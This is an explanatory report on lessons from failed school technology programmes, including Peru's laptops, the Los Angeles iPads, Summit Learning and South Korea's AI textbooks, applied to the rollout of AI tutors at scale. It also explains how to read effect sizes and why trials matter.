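# Lessons from Failed School Technology Rollouts for Deploying AI Tutors at Scale

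## What a school system commits to when it adopts an AI tutor

An AI tutor is software that helps a pupil with schoolwork in conversation. The pupil types a message, and a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce ordinary language) writes a reply. Khan Academy, an American non-profit that publishes free online lessons, launched Khanmigo, one of the first AI tutors in US schools, in 2023. Governments are now planning to offer AI tutors to whole populations of pupils. The UK government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, from April 2026, describes AI tutors for pupils in Years 9 and 10, roughly ages 13 to 15. Companies would test the tutors in schools that year, successful ones would be available nationally from 2027, and up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year could benefit.

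### What happens in a lesson

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, give lightly paraphrased exchanges from their two-year trial of Khanmigo in Tennessee middle schools. In one, a pupil working on the area of a shape enters 48, and Khanmigo replies, "Can you tell me how you got that?" The pupil types "6 x 8". Khanmigo explains that this gives the area of a rectangle and asks what to do for a triangle. The pupil writes "2 rectangles", which doesn't really answer the question, but Khanmigo builds on it by asking for the side lengths of each rectangle. The pupil answers 10 and 6, Khanmigo suggests looking at the first rectangle again, and the pupil answers 2 and 10.

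Nobody wrote those questions in advance. Computer-assisted learning, the older kind of practice software, uses exercises and hints written beforehand. It would mark 48 wrong, show a stored hint, and pick an easier or harder exercise to follow. It can be good at picking that exercise, but it can't use "2 rectangles". *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (Burns, 2026), a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, adds that pupils can ask follow-up questions in their own words and admit confusion without classmates listening. But no teacher has checked the replies before pupils read them. Burns lists accuracy and pupils' possible dependence on the tool among the new concerns.

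The two kinds of software often come in one package. Khanmigo is a chat window next to Khan Academy's ordinary exercises, so when pupils who use it improve, the exercises may be the cause. Progress is also hard to measure because a pupil who solves ten problems with a tutor's help may still be unable to solve the eleventh alone. Researchers therefore care about unassisted tests, which pupils take without the AI tutor.

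### What adoption commits a system to

A ministry or district that adopts an AI tutor commits to providing licences and devices, taking responsibility for pupil data, setting aside teachers' time, and working on lesson materials. It also relies on the tutor for part of children's schooling.

The licence is usually the smallest of these commitments. Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of the Khan Academy package at about $15 per pupil a year, or $1.5 million for a district of 100,000 pupils. Intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per pupil. But the $15 covers only what the district added to its existing daily remedial sessions, which lasted 25 to 40 minutes and had a specialist or teacher in charge of roughly four to eight pupils. A system without such sessions would face a much larger bill. Each pupil also needs a working device, and schools need a connection that can handle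 several classes logging on at once. The UK government is putting an additional £325 million into school connectivity up to 2029/30, for all uses, not only tutoring.

An AI tutor also collects data on pupils, including whatever they type as well as their marks. In Tennessee the platform automatically imported each pupil's latest test scores to set exercises at the right level. The UK government has promised that companies will not train AI models on pupils' work without parental permission. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, from Stanford University's National Student Support Accelerator (NSSA), which studies tutoring, advises districts to have formal data protection agreements in place before deployment and to train the adults involved in handling personal information.

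Teachers' time is the commitment buyers most easily underestimate. Someone has to run the sessions, monitor pupils' progress on the dashboard, and correct the software when it places a pupil at the wrong level. Without this work, the product goes mostly unused. NSSA cites a study of 181,000 pupils with access to a supplementary maths platform, in which 41% never logged on and only 5% reached the recommended 30 minutes a week. Differences between teachers, schools and districts accounted for 57% of the variation in use. Researchers call the amount of use "dosage", and it matters in almost every result that follows.

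Lesson materials also need work. England requires its AI tutors to match the national curriculum. Providers and researchers interviewed by NSSA repeatedly said that AI-generated materials should be part of an existing curriculum and that a person should vet them before pupils see them. This vetting has to be repeated as curricula and models change.

The last commitment is pupils' time, which appears in no budget. Time with an AI tutor replaces something else. In Tennessee, pupils with and without Khanmigo attended the same remedial sessions at the same rate (94%), so the practice displaced other remedial work and added no time. Half an hour a week over a 36-week school year is 18 hours per pupil, or 1.8 million hours across a district of 100,000 pupils. If the displaced teaching was better, pupils cannot get those hours back. A cohort, meaning the pupils who move through school together,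 normally takes Year 9 once, so better software for a later cohort does not help it. A lasting gain or loss among pupils who went through school under a programme, compared with pupils who did not, is called a cohort effect.

### How to read an effect size

Whether those hours were well spent is a question about test scores, and researchers answer it with an effect size. They take the average score of pupils with the programme, subtract the average of comparable pupils without it, and divide by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores normally spread among pupils:

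effect size = (average with the programme − average without it) ÷ SD

Suppose a test has an average score of 500 and a standard deviation (SD) of 100. A programme that raises the average to 510 has an effect size of 0.1 SD, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

That is a small effect by the old textbook convention, which Jacob Cohen proposed in the 1960s and which counts 0.2 SD as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, points out that Cohen relied on a handful of tightly controlled laboratory experiments, mostly on undergraduates. Kraft collected 747 randomised trials of education programmes that measured results with standardised tests, and found a median effect of 0.10 SD. On that basis, Kraft suggests calling effects under 0.05 small and those of 0.20 or more large. By fifth grade (age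 10 or 11), pupils improve by about 0.40 SD or less over an entire school year, including what they learn outside school. Evans and Yuan (2022) found the same median effect of 0.10 SD across 96 trials in low- and middle-income countries, with a quarter of effects at 0.01 or below.

Trials of maths practice software generally find gains between 0.05 and 0.20 SD, according to Oreopoulos and Low's summary of the field. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2024) pooled 89 randomised trials of human tutoring in *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* and found an average gain of 0.288 SD. The hope behind AI tutors is that conversation will bring software's gains closer to those of human tutoring.

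The effect of human tutoring shrinks as programmes grow. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, gathered 265 trials of human tutoring with an average effect of 0.42 SD. Among programmes that resembled what a US district would run and were judged by independent standardised tests, the effect was 0.21 SD for those with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more. A ministry should probably compare an AI tutor with the 0.16 SD figure, because that is the effect it could realistically get from human tutoring.

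| Effect size | Pupil at the 50th percentile moves to about the | Pupil at the 10th percentile moves to about the | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 52nd | 11th | Maths practice software, low end |
| 0.10 SD | 54th | 12th | Median trial of an education programme |
| 0.16 SD | 56th | 13th | Human tutoring for 1,000 pupils or more |
| 0.20 SD | 58th | 14th | Maths practice software, high end |
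| 0.30 SD | 62nd | 16th | Human tutoring, average across trials |

The percentile columns assume that scores follow a bell curve.

Claims of much larger effects deserve suspicion. Technologists who promote tutoring, among them Khan Academy's founder Sal Khan, have cited an effect of 2 SD, enough to move an average pupil to the 98th percentile. The figure comes from experiments in the 1980s in which doctoral students of the psychologist Benjamin Bloom taught pupils probability or cartography for three or four weeks and then tested them on those topics. Narrow tests that researchers design around the lesson often give effects two to four times larger than broad state tests do. Small trials also inflate effects. In Kraft's collection, the median effect was 0.24 SD in studies with 100 pupils or fewer and 0.03 SD in studies with more than 2,000.

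### What a trial can tell a buyer

An effect size is only as reliable as the comparison behind it. If schools let pupils choose whether to use an AI tutor, keen pupils will use it most, and the effects of their keenness will be mistaken for effects of the software. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lot who gets the programme, so the two groups are alike on average at the start, and a later difference between them comes from the programme or from chance. Because pupils in one class share a teacher and a timetable, researchers often draw lots for whole grades or schools instead of individual pupils, in what is called a cluster-randomised trial.

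Even a good trial yields two estimates of a programme's effect. One is the effect on pupils who used it. The other is the intent-to-treat effect, the average over everyone offered it, including those who ignored it. If a tutor raises its users' scores by 0.2 SD and has no effect on anyone else, and half the pupils use it, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.1 SD. Kraft reports that in Chicago high schools, daily human tutoring raised maths scores by 0.23 SD among pupils who received it and by 0.13 SD across all those offered it. Vendors have an incentive to quote the effect on users. But a school system pays for the offer, so the intent-to-treat effect is the better figure for planning, and Kraft and colleagues prefer it in their tutoring review for that reason.

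A teaching method that works can still achieve little if pupils don't get enough of it. The Hechinger Report described a randomised study of human tutoring in the 2023–24 school year, with 9,000 pupils in the tutored group and 11,000 in the comparison group. Tutoring added only one or two months' worth of learning. Each minute seemed to help as much as in earlier trials, but pupils got too few minutes.

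Most trials test pupils soon after the programme ends, when effects are largest. Fade-out is the shrinking of an effect after that point. For example, a gain of 0.10 SD in June might be 0.04 SD a year later. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (2025) analysed 87 randomised trials that followed pupils up and found that many effects fade quickly. *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational Intervention Effects* describes how, in some of the best-known programmes, test-score gains faded and benefits appeared again years later. So a test at the end of a pilot year can't show which benefits a cohort will keep.

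### When to expand, and what to have ready

England is trying to build its AI tutoring programme and the evidence for it at the same time. By late June 2026 the government had picked six companies to develop its tutors (Computer Weekly, *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners*, 2026). Earlier that month its main education research body had opened a £2.5 million fund to fill an "urgent evidence gap" on how AI affects learning (Kenney, *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*, 2026). When ministers first announced the trials, experts said the evidence was still "in its infancy" (Chantler-Hicks, *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, 2026). On 1 December, Tes reported a new study that found AI tutors "less effective" than humans for teaching maths (*AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths*, 2026).

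There is a serious case for England's speed. The pupils who would gain most from a private tutor mostly can't afford one, and Burns stresses countries with few teachers and large classes. At $15 per pupil, even a gain of 0.05 SD would be a bargain by the standards of education spending. For a pupil who would otherwise get no individual help, how the tutor compares with a good human teacher matters little. Waiting for proof also affects pupils, since some will leave school before it arrives.

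The main reason for caution is that promising programmes often disappoint. *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (Kraft, 2023) reports that 36% of effects in education trials were below 0.05 SD, and unpublished failures would push the share higher. A US federal fund backed 67 programmes because earlier studies had found that they worked, but only 12 produced significant gains when they expanded. By the arithmetic above, an AI tutor that produced no significant gains would still take up 18 hours of each pupil's year, plus whatever teachers gave up to run it.

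A ministry or district must decide when the evidence is good enough to expand its use of an AI tutor, and what must be in place in case that judgement is wrong. These decisions depend on each other. A system that can withdraw the tutor within a term, because it kept its old lessons and can cancel the contract, can reasonably expand on weaker evidence than one that has discarded its textbooks and signed a five-year contract.

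## What went wrong in earlier device and software programmes

School systems were buying technology for whole populations of pupils long before AI tutors, and several found out how it affected learning only after they had spent the money. Peru's education ministry gave out hundreds of thousands of laptops. The Los Angeles school district set out to buy an iPad for every pupil. Several hundred American schools individually signed up for Summit Learning, a free online platform. These national, district and school-level decisions cover most of the ways a school system might adopt an AI tutor.

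### Laptops in rural Peru

In 2005 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced a sturdy laptop for children in poor regions that would sell for $100. Their foundation, One Laptop per Child, wanted every child aged 6 to 12 to own one. It expected children to learn by exploring the laptop and working together, and it offered little guidance on how teachers should use it. Governments paid about $200 per laptop, according to Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues in *Technology and Child Development* (2012), who ran the first large randomised trial of the programme.

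Peru bought 902,000 One Laptop per Child laptops, more than any other country, for roughly $180 million before training and repairs. Each laptop cost nearly half of the $438 that the country spent per primary pupil in 2008. The ministry began that year with 40,000 laptops for about 500 small schools in poor areas, and gave priority to schools with electricity and an internet connection. Most of the poorest schools that remained had no internet, so the ministry dropped the internet criterion. It chose 39 applications for the laptops, including a word processor, puzzles and music programs, and added about 200 e-books.

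In national tests, only 17% of second-graders reached the required standard in language and 7% in maths, so the ministry had good reason to act. But earlier research gave little support for buying laptops. Programmes that only put more computers into schools had typically left maths and language scores unchanged, while software written to teach a subject had raised scores in some trials. Nobody had run a large trial of One Laptop per Child itself.

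The ministry allowed a randomised trial, which is unusual. Researchers drew lots among schools on its priority list. Of the 319 schools in the final sample, 209 received a laptop for every pupil and teacher, mostly around August 2009, and 110 served as the comparison. The researchers tested pupils about 15 months later. By then the laptop schools had 1.18 computers per pupil, against 0.12 in the comparison schools, and 82% of their pupils had used a computer at school in the previous week, against 26%.

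In Cristia and colleagues' study of One Laptop per Child in Peru, average maths and language scores differed by 0.003 SD between schools with and without the programme, which is almost no difference. But the study could rule out only gains above 0.11 SD, and the median trial in Kraft's collection found 0.10 SD, so it could have missed a gain of ordinary size. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) later ruled out gains above 0.05 SD, using more schools and ten years of data.

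Usage logs from the laptops help explain the result. A typical session lasted about 40 minutes. General tools such as the word processor and the browser made up about 45% of the applications pupils opened, games 18% and music 14%. None of the software followed the maths or language curriculum, and nobody had told teachers which activity suited which lesson. Pupils with laptops spent no more time on homework or reading than comparison pupils, even though each laptop held 200 books and only 26% of comparison pupils had more than five at home.

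Many laptops stayed at school. The ministry would not replace broken or stolen machines, so some principals refused to let students take them home and some parents didn't want to risk having to pay for one. Thieves took only 0.3% of the laptops, though.

Cristia and colleagues published their results in February 2012, four years after the programme began. By then Peru had its 902,000 laptops and had started sending some to the comparison schools.

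### iPads in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the United States, planned to give a device to every teacher and each of its 640,000 pupils, at a cost of more than $1 billion. Officials promised more engaging lessons and equal access to technology for poorer pupils. They also wanted pupils ready for the computer-based tests due in 2015 on the Common Core, a set of maths and English standards shared by many US states.

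The school board approved the Common Core Technology Project's contract with Apple on 18 June 2013. The district hired a project director in July, and the first of 47 schools received iPads in August. The original plan was for every remaining school to have them by December 2014 (Margolin, Haynes and colleagues, *Evaluation of the Common Core Technology Project*, 2014).

Each iPad cost the Los Angeles school district $768. Between $150 and $300 of that went to the publisher Pearson for a three-year licence to a digital curriculum, which had only a few sample lessons per grade when the district bought it, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *L.A. District's Contract With Apple, Pearson Criticized in Report* (2014). In March 2014, whole units were still missing in every grade.

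A committee of the district's school board concluded in 2014 that nobody had offered evidence that tablets, or iPads in particular, were the best device for all pupils. It did think that choosing a single device was reasonable given the deadlines, and that $768 was below the retail price of the whole package. But useful guidance was already available before the purchase. In *Evaluation of LAUSD's Instructional Technology Initiative*, Margolin, Heppen and colleagues (2015) cite reviews from 2006 and 2010 which found that schemes to give each pupil a computer depend on committed principals, reliable wireless connections and support for teachers.

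In September 2013, within weeks of the rollout, 185 pupils at three high schools deleted the software that filtered their web access. The district took back the iPads at those schools and told other schools to keep theirs on campus, so staff at some high schools spent lesson time handing out and collecting tablets.

In November the board ordered an outside evaluation, and the following May the American Institutes for Research, a non-profit, sent observers into 245 classrooms. They saw Pearson's curriculum in use in one. Education Week's *L.A. District Finds Use of iPad Curriculum Limited* (2014) led with that figure, which is slightly unfair because 53 of the classrooms were in schools outside the programme, and the visits fell in the last month of the school year, when some schools had already packed their iPads away. Still, observers saw the curriculum in use in only one of the 192 classrooms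 in programme schools, while teachers in 48% of those classrooms were using iPads for something else.

Superintendent John Deasy ended the contract in August 2014, after journalists revealed that he and a deputy had exchanged emails with Apple and Pearson before bidding opened. Deasy said the emails concerned a separate pilot. By then the district had bought about 120,000 iPads, according to THE Journal's *LAUSD 'Extremely Dissatisfied' with Pearson and Apple, Demands Refund* (2015). At $768 each, that would be about $92 million. Deasy resigned in October. Pearson later agreed to repay $6.45 million (Education Week, 2015). A two-year federal investigation ended without charges (Molnar, 2017).

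Journalists exposed the procurement problems, the board's committee documented them, and the evaluators found that teachers made little use of the curriculum. Nobody found out whether pupils learned more. Margolin and colleagues had planned to look at early pupil outcomes in the second year, but dropped the question because the programme kept changing.

### Summit Learning

Summit Public Schools is a small network of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, mainly in California. Its teaching model combined long projects, a mentor for each pupil, and an online platform where pupils worked through material at their own pace. Priscilla Chan, who is married to Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg, toured one of the schools in 2014, and Facebook engineers soon began building the platform. The couple's philanthropic company, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, later took over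 that work.

The promises were large. Barnum reports in *Mark Zuckerberg tried to revolutionize American education with technology* that Zuckerberg suggested in 2017 that personalised learning of this kind could lift an average pupil to the 98th percentile. That would be a gain of 2 SD, the size Bloom's students found in short experiments. A 2016 grant report set a goal of reaching about 50,000 schools by 2025, or half the public schools in the country.

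Schools joined Summit Learning's free platform one at a time, and no authority ever decided to adopt it on the scale it reached. In 2016–17 the programme had 132 partner schools with 20,275 pupils in 27 states, according to Summit figures reproduced by the National Education Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Colorado. Two years later it had about 380 schools and 72,000 pupils. Sarah Reckhow, a political scientist quoted in Chalkbeat's *Summit Learning declined to be studied, then cited collaboration with Harvard researchers* (2019), worried that districts examine a free programme less carefully than one they have to pay for.

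As evidence for its programme, Summit pointed to research on ideas such as project-based learning, and to its own graduates' success in getting into college. The psychologist Daniel Willingham told Chalkbeat that this made the programme "research-inspired", which is weaker support than a test of the programme itself. The main outside study of Summit's own schools, by the Stanford research group CREDO in 2017, found modest declines in reading and no clear effect in maths, though it covered only a small portion of the network's pupils.

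From late 2016, Summit worked with Harvard professors Tom Kane and Martin West to plan an evaluation and helped pay for the planning, but it then turned the study down. Its website continued to cite a collaboration with their research centre, and schools used that apparent endorsement to defend adopting the programme.

Summit's founder, Diane Tavenner, had objections to a randomised study that any ministry will hear again. If 500 schools wanted the programme and a lottery gave it to 250, the other 250 would go without help they could have had. Tests, attendance and discipline records would miss much of what Summit was trying to teach. A study would also burden teachers, and Tavenner feared that it would keep Summit from changing a product that was still improving.

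Kane and West had offered designs without a lottery, comparing Summit pupils with others in the same school or with similar schools elsewhere. They had also proposed surveys on things Summit cared about, such as whether pupils felt in control of their work. To the objection that the product was still changing, they replied that if the programme was changing so much that any measurement would soon be useless, it was too early to have it in hundreds of schools. The same argument applies to AI tutors, because companies replace the underlying models every few months. Tavenner's point about the 250 schools is harder to dismiss, but it assumes that the programme helps, which the proposed study would have tested.

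Summit reached about 400 schools, under 1% of its goal. According to K-12 Dive, a quarter of the schools that adopted it before 2018–19 had dropped it. Pupils and parents in some places had protested publicly. By the time Chalkbeat reported in January 2019 that the evidence was missing, the platform was already in all those schools.

### Software that raised scores in India

Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019), in *Disrupting Education?*, studied after-school centres in Delhi that used Mindspark, a computer-assisted learning program that sets maths and Hindi exercises at each pupil's current level. A lottery decided which applicants attended free. After four and a half months, the intent-to-treat estimates showed that applicants who won the lottery scored 0.37 SD higher in maths and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi than those who lost. Muralidharan and Singh later added the software to the timetable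 in government schools, where pupils also gained, though more slowly.

The most obvious difference from Peru is that Mindspark's exercises taught the subjects on the test. Mindspark also gave pupils at widely different levels suitable work, which is hard for one teacher with a large class. Its centres held 90-minute sessions on top of the school day, with half the time spent at the computer and half in a small group with a teaching assistant. That makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from the software. Cueto and colleagues think gains from technology in developing countries often come from structured programmes that add teaching time and guide what pupils do.

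Extra time may matter more than the software. Linden (2008) tested a different maths program in India. Pupils did worse when it replaced ordinary lessons, but not when they used it after school, in addition to them. VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), by the Peruvian team, lists Linden's study among the negative results, next to the positive one from Delhi. Together, the Indian studies suggest that a good program can do harm when it replaces good teaching. An AI tutor that displaces part of a lesson runs the same risk.

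While the programme was small, the Delhi researchers also had a comparison group and attendance records. The applicants had volunteered for the centres, though, and were probably keener than typical pupils, so a ministry should expect less from compulsory use.

### The faults that recur

The most common fault was buying hardware before deciding how teachers would use it in lessons. Peru's ministry left pupils to learn from the devices on their own. In Los Angeles, reviewers from the US Education Department found no district technology plan, goals or measures of success, according to LA School Report. The district did not set up a task force to develop a vision until spring 2015, almost two years after the purchase. In the classrooms that evaluators visited, teachers most often used technology for whole-class teaching, typically with a worksheet or writing prompt projected on a screen, which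 doesn't need a tablet for every child. Some of the schools furthest ahead in the second year had received their devices late, and Margolin and colleagues suggest that the extra months to plan may have helped.

Deadlines also drove decisions that should have depended on readiness. Los Angeles had a serious reason to hurry, because pupils who had never used a computer would be at a disadvantage in the new tests. But an administrator estimated that each iPad took about five minutes to set up. At that rate, setup would take about 2,500 hours for the first 30,490 pupils and more than 53,000 hours for 640,000, or nearly two working years for each of the project's 14 technicians. The district had allowed 16 months. A former teacher hired by the district to support schools described the early goal as "just get the devices out". In the second year, some schools still waited until January or February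 for devices.

Procurement added to the problems caused by rushing. The district cut the required warranty from five years to three only after it had narrowed 13 bidders to three finalists, so the eliminated companies could not offer lower prices for the shorter warranty. The committee warned that such late changes look like manipulation. South Korea's government also introduced AI textbooks on a tight political timetable.

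Only Peru had a proper comparison group. The Los Angeles evaluators visited four schools outside the iPad programme, but those schools were running their own technology projects, and the visits recorded how teachers used devices, not what pupils learned. Summit declined evaluation designs both with and without a lottery. Peru is much poorer than the United States, yet its ministry withheld laptops from a third of the sampled schools for long enough to learn something about their effects. Budgets and production schedules usually force a large programme to reach some schools later than others, so choosing the later schools by lot takes little extra effort.

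Even programmes that measured use did so poorly. In Los Angeles, the district could tell which iPads had connected to its network. In May and early June 2014, 82% of pupils' iPads had done so within 30 days, but one connection was enough to count, and almost nobody was using the curriculum the district had paid for. In Peru, fieldworkers had to copy the records from individual laptops and got them for 76% of the children they sampled, so the ministry had no regular way of seeing that pupils mostly opened general tools, games and music. Use of an AI tutor is easier to measure because the provider logs every conversation, but counting logins would repeat the Los Angeles mistake.

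Teacher preparation was another problem in Los Angeles, which paid for its iPads with bonds that voters had approved for school construction. The bonds could pay for devices and for staff to distribute them, but not for training teachers. The district's 14 support staff, all qualified teachers, could therefore coach only a small leadership group in each school, and they spent most of their time on technical problems. Only about 42% of the staff who received an iPad attended the introductory training, which lasted two or three days.

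Attendance at teacher training alone would not have solved the problem. About 70% of teachers in Peru's laptop schools took a 40-hour course on using the machines in lessons. But when Cueto and colleagues surveyed teachers in 2013, those in the programme were no more skilled with the laptops than those outside it, and computer use in class had risen only a little.

### Whether these programmes failed

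Journalists and researchers often call all three programmes failures, but the evidence supports that word to different degrees.

There is strong evidence that Peru's laptops failed to raise maths and language scores. Even if the true effect was slightly above zero, that is a bad result for the price, because the same money would have paid for other things the schools lacked. The programme partly met the foundation's other aim, which was for poor children to have computers and know how to use them. Most pupils learned to operate the laptop, and they correctly answered about 60% of the test questions on word processing and searching for information. The later survey found that these skills carried over only slightly to ordinary computers. Cristia and colleagues also found a gain of 0.11 SD on tests of reasoning, verbal fluency and processing speed, about five months of normal progress. That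 estimate was statistically uncertain, and the later study found no such gain.

Los Angeles failed at procurement and at keeping to its timetable, but it is unknown whether the iPads failed pupils. A federal civil rights office had identified 29 of the first 47 schools as short of teaching resources, so the programme did put devices where pupils had least. Primary schools kept more than 90% of their iPads in use throughout the first year, though an iPad counted as in use if it connected just once a month. In the second year, 26 schools let pupils take devices home, with no major incident. The district also limited its losses by holding back most of a billion-dollar plan after the first year went badly.

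There is less evidence of harm than the criticism suggests, and the clearest cases come from outside these three programmes. They include Linden's trial and a study of home computers in Romania, where children who got a computer earned lower school grades but did better on a reasoning test. In Peru, Cueto and colleagues found that the share of pupils moving up a grade each year was about one percentage point lower in the laptop schools.

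Summit is the hardest to judge. Truthdig's *Mark Zuckerberg and His Failed Attempt To Revolutionize Education* reports that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative has pointed to schools that had good experiences and to a survey in which nearly all school leaders said Summit had made a positive difference. Those leaders may well be right about their own schools, but their answers can't show what their pupils would have learned otherwise, and the survey is weaker evidence still if it left out the schools that had quit. After more than $100 million from Chan and Zuckerberg, there is still no sound estimate of whether the 72,000 pupils on the platform in early 2019 learned more or less than they would have without it.

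## South Korea's AI textbooks, 2023 to 2026

South Korea came closer than Peru, Los Angeles or Summit to giving every pupil an AI tutor. In 2023 its education ministry decided to require every school to use AI textbooks from March 2025. Two months before the start date, it made them optional, and in August 2025, after one semester, parliament took away their legal status as textbooks.

### What the ministry planned

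Education minister Lee Ju-ho presented the plan for AI textbooks on 8 June 2023. *AI 디지털교과서 추진방안(안)* ("Implementation plan for AI digital textbooks", 2023) opens with the problem that a teacher with dozens of pupils ends up teaching the average one. It cites Bloom for the idea that one-to-one teaching works best. Families' spending on private tuition had also been rising, and the ministry hoped that personal help at school would reduce it and narrow the gap between richer and poorer pupils.

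Every AI textbook had to offer ten core functions, including a diagnosis of what each pupil knew, recommended exercises, dashboards for pupils, parents and teachers, and an "AI tutor" that gave step-by-step hints and answered questions. The ministry named generative AI as an option for publishers, but its plan didn't require a large language model, so some of these tutors may have been closer to computer-assisted learning than to Khanmigo. Korea's experience is therefore much more useful for learning what happens when a ministry orders, schedules and withdraws such software than for judging how well conversation teaches.

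The first books covered maths, English and computer science, plus Korean for special education. Most were for grades 3 and 4 of primary school and the first year of middle and high school. The ministry planned to add more grades and subjects each year until 2028, for a total of 96 volumes. It left out the two youngest grades and subjects such as music, art and physical education.

The ministry added subjects in stages, but no stage depended on how the previous one had gone. Publishers had to finish the 2026 books by May 2025, two months after the first ones reached pupils. The ministry promised studies over one, three, five and ten years and said it would use the findings when it added subjects, but the research would start only after the launch. If every school began in the same month, the researchers would also have no comparison schools.

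The ministry knew that pupils might not use the AI textbooks, because few used the earlier digital ones. Korea had developed those slowly, with prototypes from 2008, a trial in 296 schools from 2014 to 2017, and general release from 2018. In 2022, 13.1% of pupils in grades 3 to 6 logged in, as did 15.2% in middle school and 8.7% in high school. The ministry attributed the low use partly to content that barely differed from the printed books, and expected AI to fix it.

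### Eighteen months instead of 33

In December 2025 South Korea's state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, reported on how the ministry had carried out the plan. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection*, the ministry had decided on a 2025 start in seven internal meetings. It later held 22 roundtables, forums and workshops on the detailed plans, but it never asked pupils, parents or the teachers who would use the books whether or when to introduce them, or whether to make them compulsory.

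The date made some sense because a new national curriculum was due in 2025 and publishers were already preparing new printed books for it in the same grades. Ambition also played a part. *AI 디지털교과서 검정 체제 개선 및 개발 확산 지원 연구 보고서* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2023), a study for the ministry, describes a policy of being first in the world to introduce AI textbooks across public schooling.

In January 2025 the lawmaker Kang Kyung-sook, who opposed the programme, challenged the minister in parliament over its timetable. Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, reports that publishers normally get 18 months to develop a printed textbook, followed by nine months of official review and six months of preparation for schools. For the AI textbooks, the ministry allowed 12 months for development, three for review and three for preparation, which cut the total from 33 months to 18.

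Software may need less review than print in one respect, because publishers can correct it after release, and the ministry had planned a system for doing so. But publishers were building this kind of product for the first time, and the ministry, which called for products on 31 August 2023, did not supply key technical standards until December. The auditors found that publishers then had to redesign their systems. If the 12 months of development ran from the call, about a quarter of that time had passed when the standards arrived.

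The ministry had planned one classroom check, a field review of about six months. Between September 2024 and February 2025, teachers would test the approved books for stability and usefulness in lessons. Under this plan, schools still had to choose their books in September and October, before the review ended. In the end, there were only three months for preparation, which was too short for the planned review. The auditors concluded that the ministry had run no pilot.

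Training was another weak point. The plan was to train every teacher of the first subjects by the end of 2024. That December the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union surveyed 2,626 teachers, and 98.5% called the training insufficient, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down on AI education*. The union had sued the minister over the programme a month earlier, so its respondents were probably more hostile than teachers in general. Even so, a figure this high suggests that few teachers were satisfied with the training.

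### From compulsory use to school choice

The ministry told publishers on 19 October 2023 that all schools would have to adopt the textbooks. In May and June 2024, 56,505 people signed a parents' petition against them. In October the heads of the regional education offices accepted the 2025 launch but asked the ministry to adjust its plans for later years. In November the ministry still sent the regional offices a manual for compulsory selection, but late that month, The Asia Business Daily reported, it dropped Korean language, and technology and home economics, from its plans for 2026.

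President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose government had championed the project, declared martial law in December 2024, and the National Assembly impeached him. It also passed a bill to strip the AI textbooks of their textbook status. The minister warned of "significant confusion" in schools that had been preparing to use them (World Education Blog, *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea*, 2025), and the acting president vetoed the bill. But in January 2025 the ministry dropped compulsory use and let each school decide whether to use them that year.

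When the school year began in March, 33% of schools had adopted the textbooks, according to The Korea Herald. In Daegu, a conservative city where Yoon had won 75% of the vote, 98% of schools used an AI textbook in at least one subject. In more liberal regions, the share was 8% in Sejong, 9% in South Jeolla and 12% in Gwangju.

Pupils in the schools that adopted the textbooks rarely used them. The auditors examined log-ins from March to the end of May 2025 and found that, on average, 8.1% of pupils had used a textbook on more than ten days, while 60% had never logged in. The period had about 60 school days, so a pupil who opened the book once a week would have counted among the 8.1%. Use was lowest in high schools, where 72.8% of first-year pupils never opened the English book and 71.0% never opened the maths one.

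In July the auditors surveyed 513 English and maths teachers in adopting schools and found that 85.5% had never used the textbooks or had stopped. In high schools only 5.4% were still using them. The non-users' most common reason, given by 53%, was that the product was a digital copy of the printed book with little extra. The ministry had identified the same weakness in the previous generation of textbooks two years earlier.

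Rest of World's interviews were more mixed. Ko Ho-dam, a high school pupil on Jeju Island, said technical problems had delayed every class and the lessons didn't match Ko's level. Lee Hyun-joon, a high school maths teacher, found it hard to follow pupils' progress, which the dashboards should have made easy. But Kim Cha-myung, who teaches in a primary school near Seoul, said the books saved time and helped struggling pupils.

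Lee Jae Myung won the presidency in June 2025 after promising to rescind the policy. On 4 August the National Assembly passed a new version of the vetoed bill. According to Choi Jeong-yoon (2025), in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, the bill limited the legal definition of a textbook to printed books and e-books and excluded "learning support software using intelligent information technology". The law took effect on 14 August, between the two school semesters.

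Schools could still use the AI textbooks, but there was no longer a legal basis for funding their subscriptions. Financial News' *AI Textbook, Ultimately Loses Textbook Status* (2025) reported that schools might have to pay from their own budgets, and that the ministry had not yet decided what support to offer. According to Kang's figures, the share of schools using the textbooks had fallen from 37% to 19% (2,095 schools) by the autumn.

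### What the reversal cost

Auditors put state spending on preparing the AI textbooks between 2023 and 2025 at 1.41 trillion won, or about $900 million at the June 2026 exchange rate, according to *AI textbook project backed by 1.4 trillion won in public funds* (Hong, 2026). Publishers estimate that they invested a further 800 billion won, or about $520 million, which includes sales and operations staff as well as content and software.

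The reversal did not waste all of that money. Rest of World's slightly lower figure for public spending, 1.2 trillion won, includes equipment and teacher training, and schools can use tablets for other things. Under the plan, schools chose printed and AI textbooks separately, so most classes that dropped the AI textbook still had a printed one.

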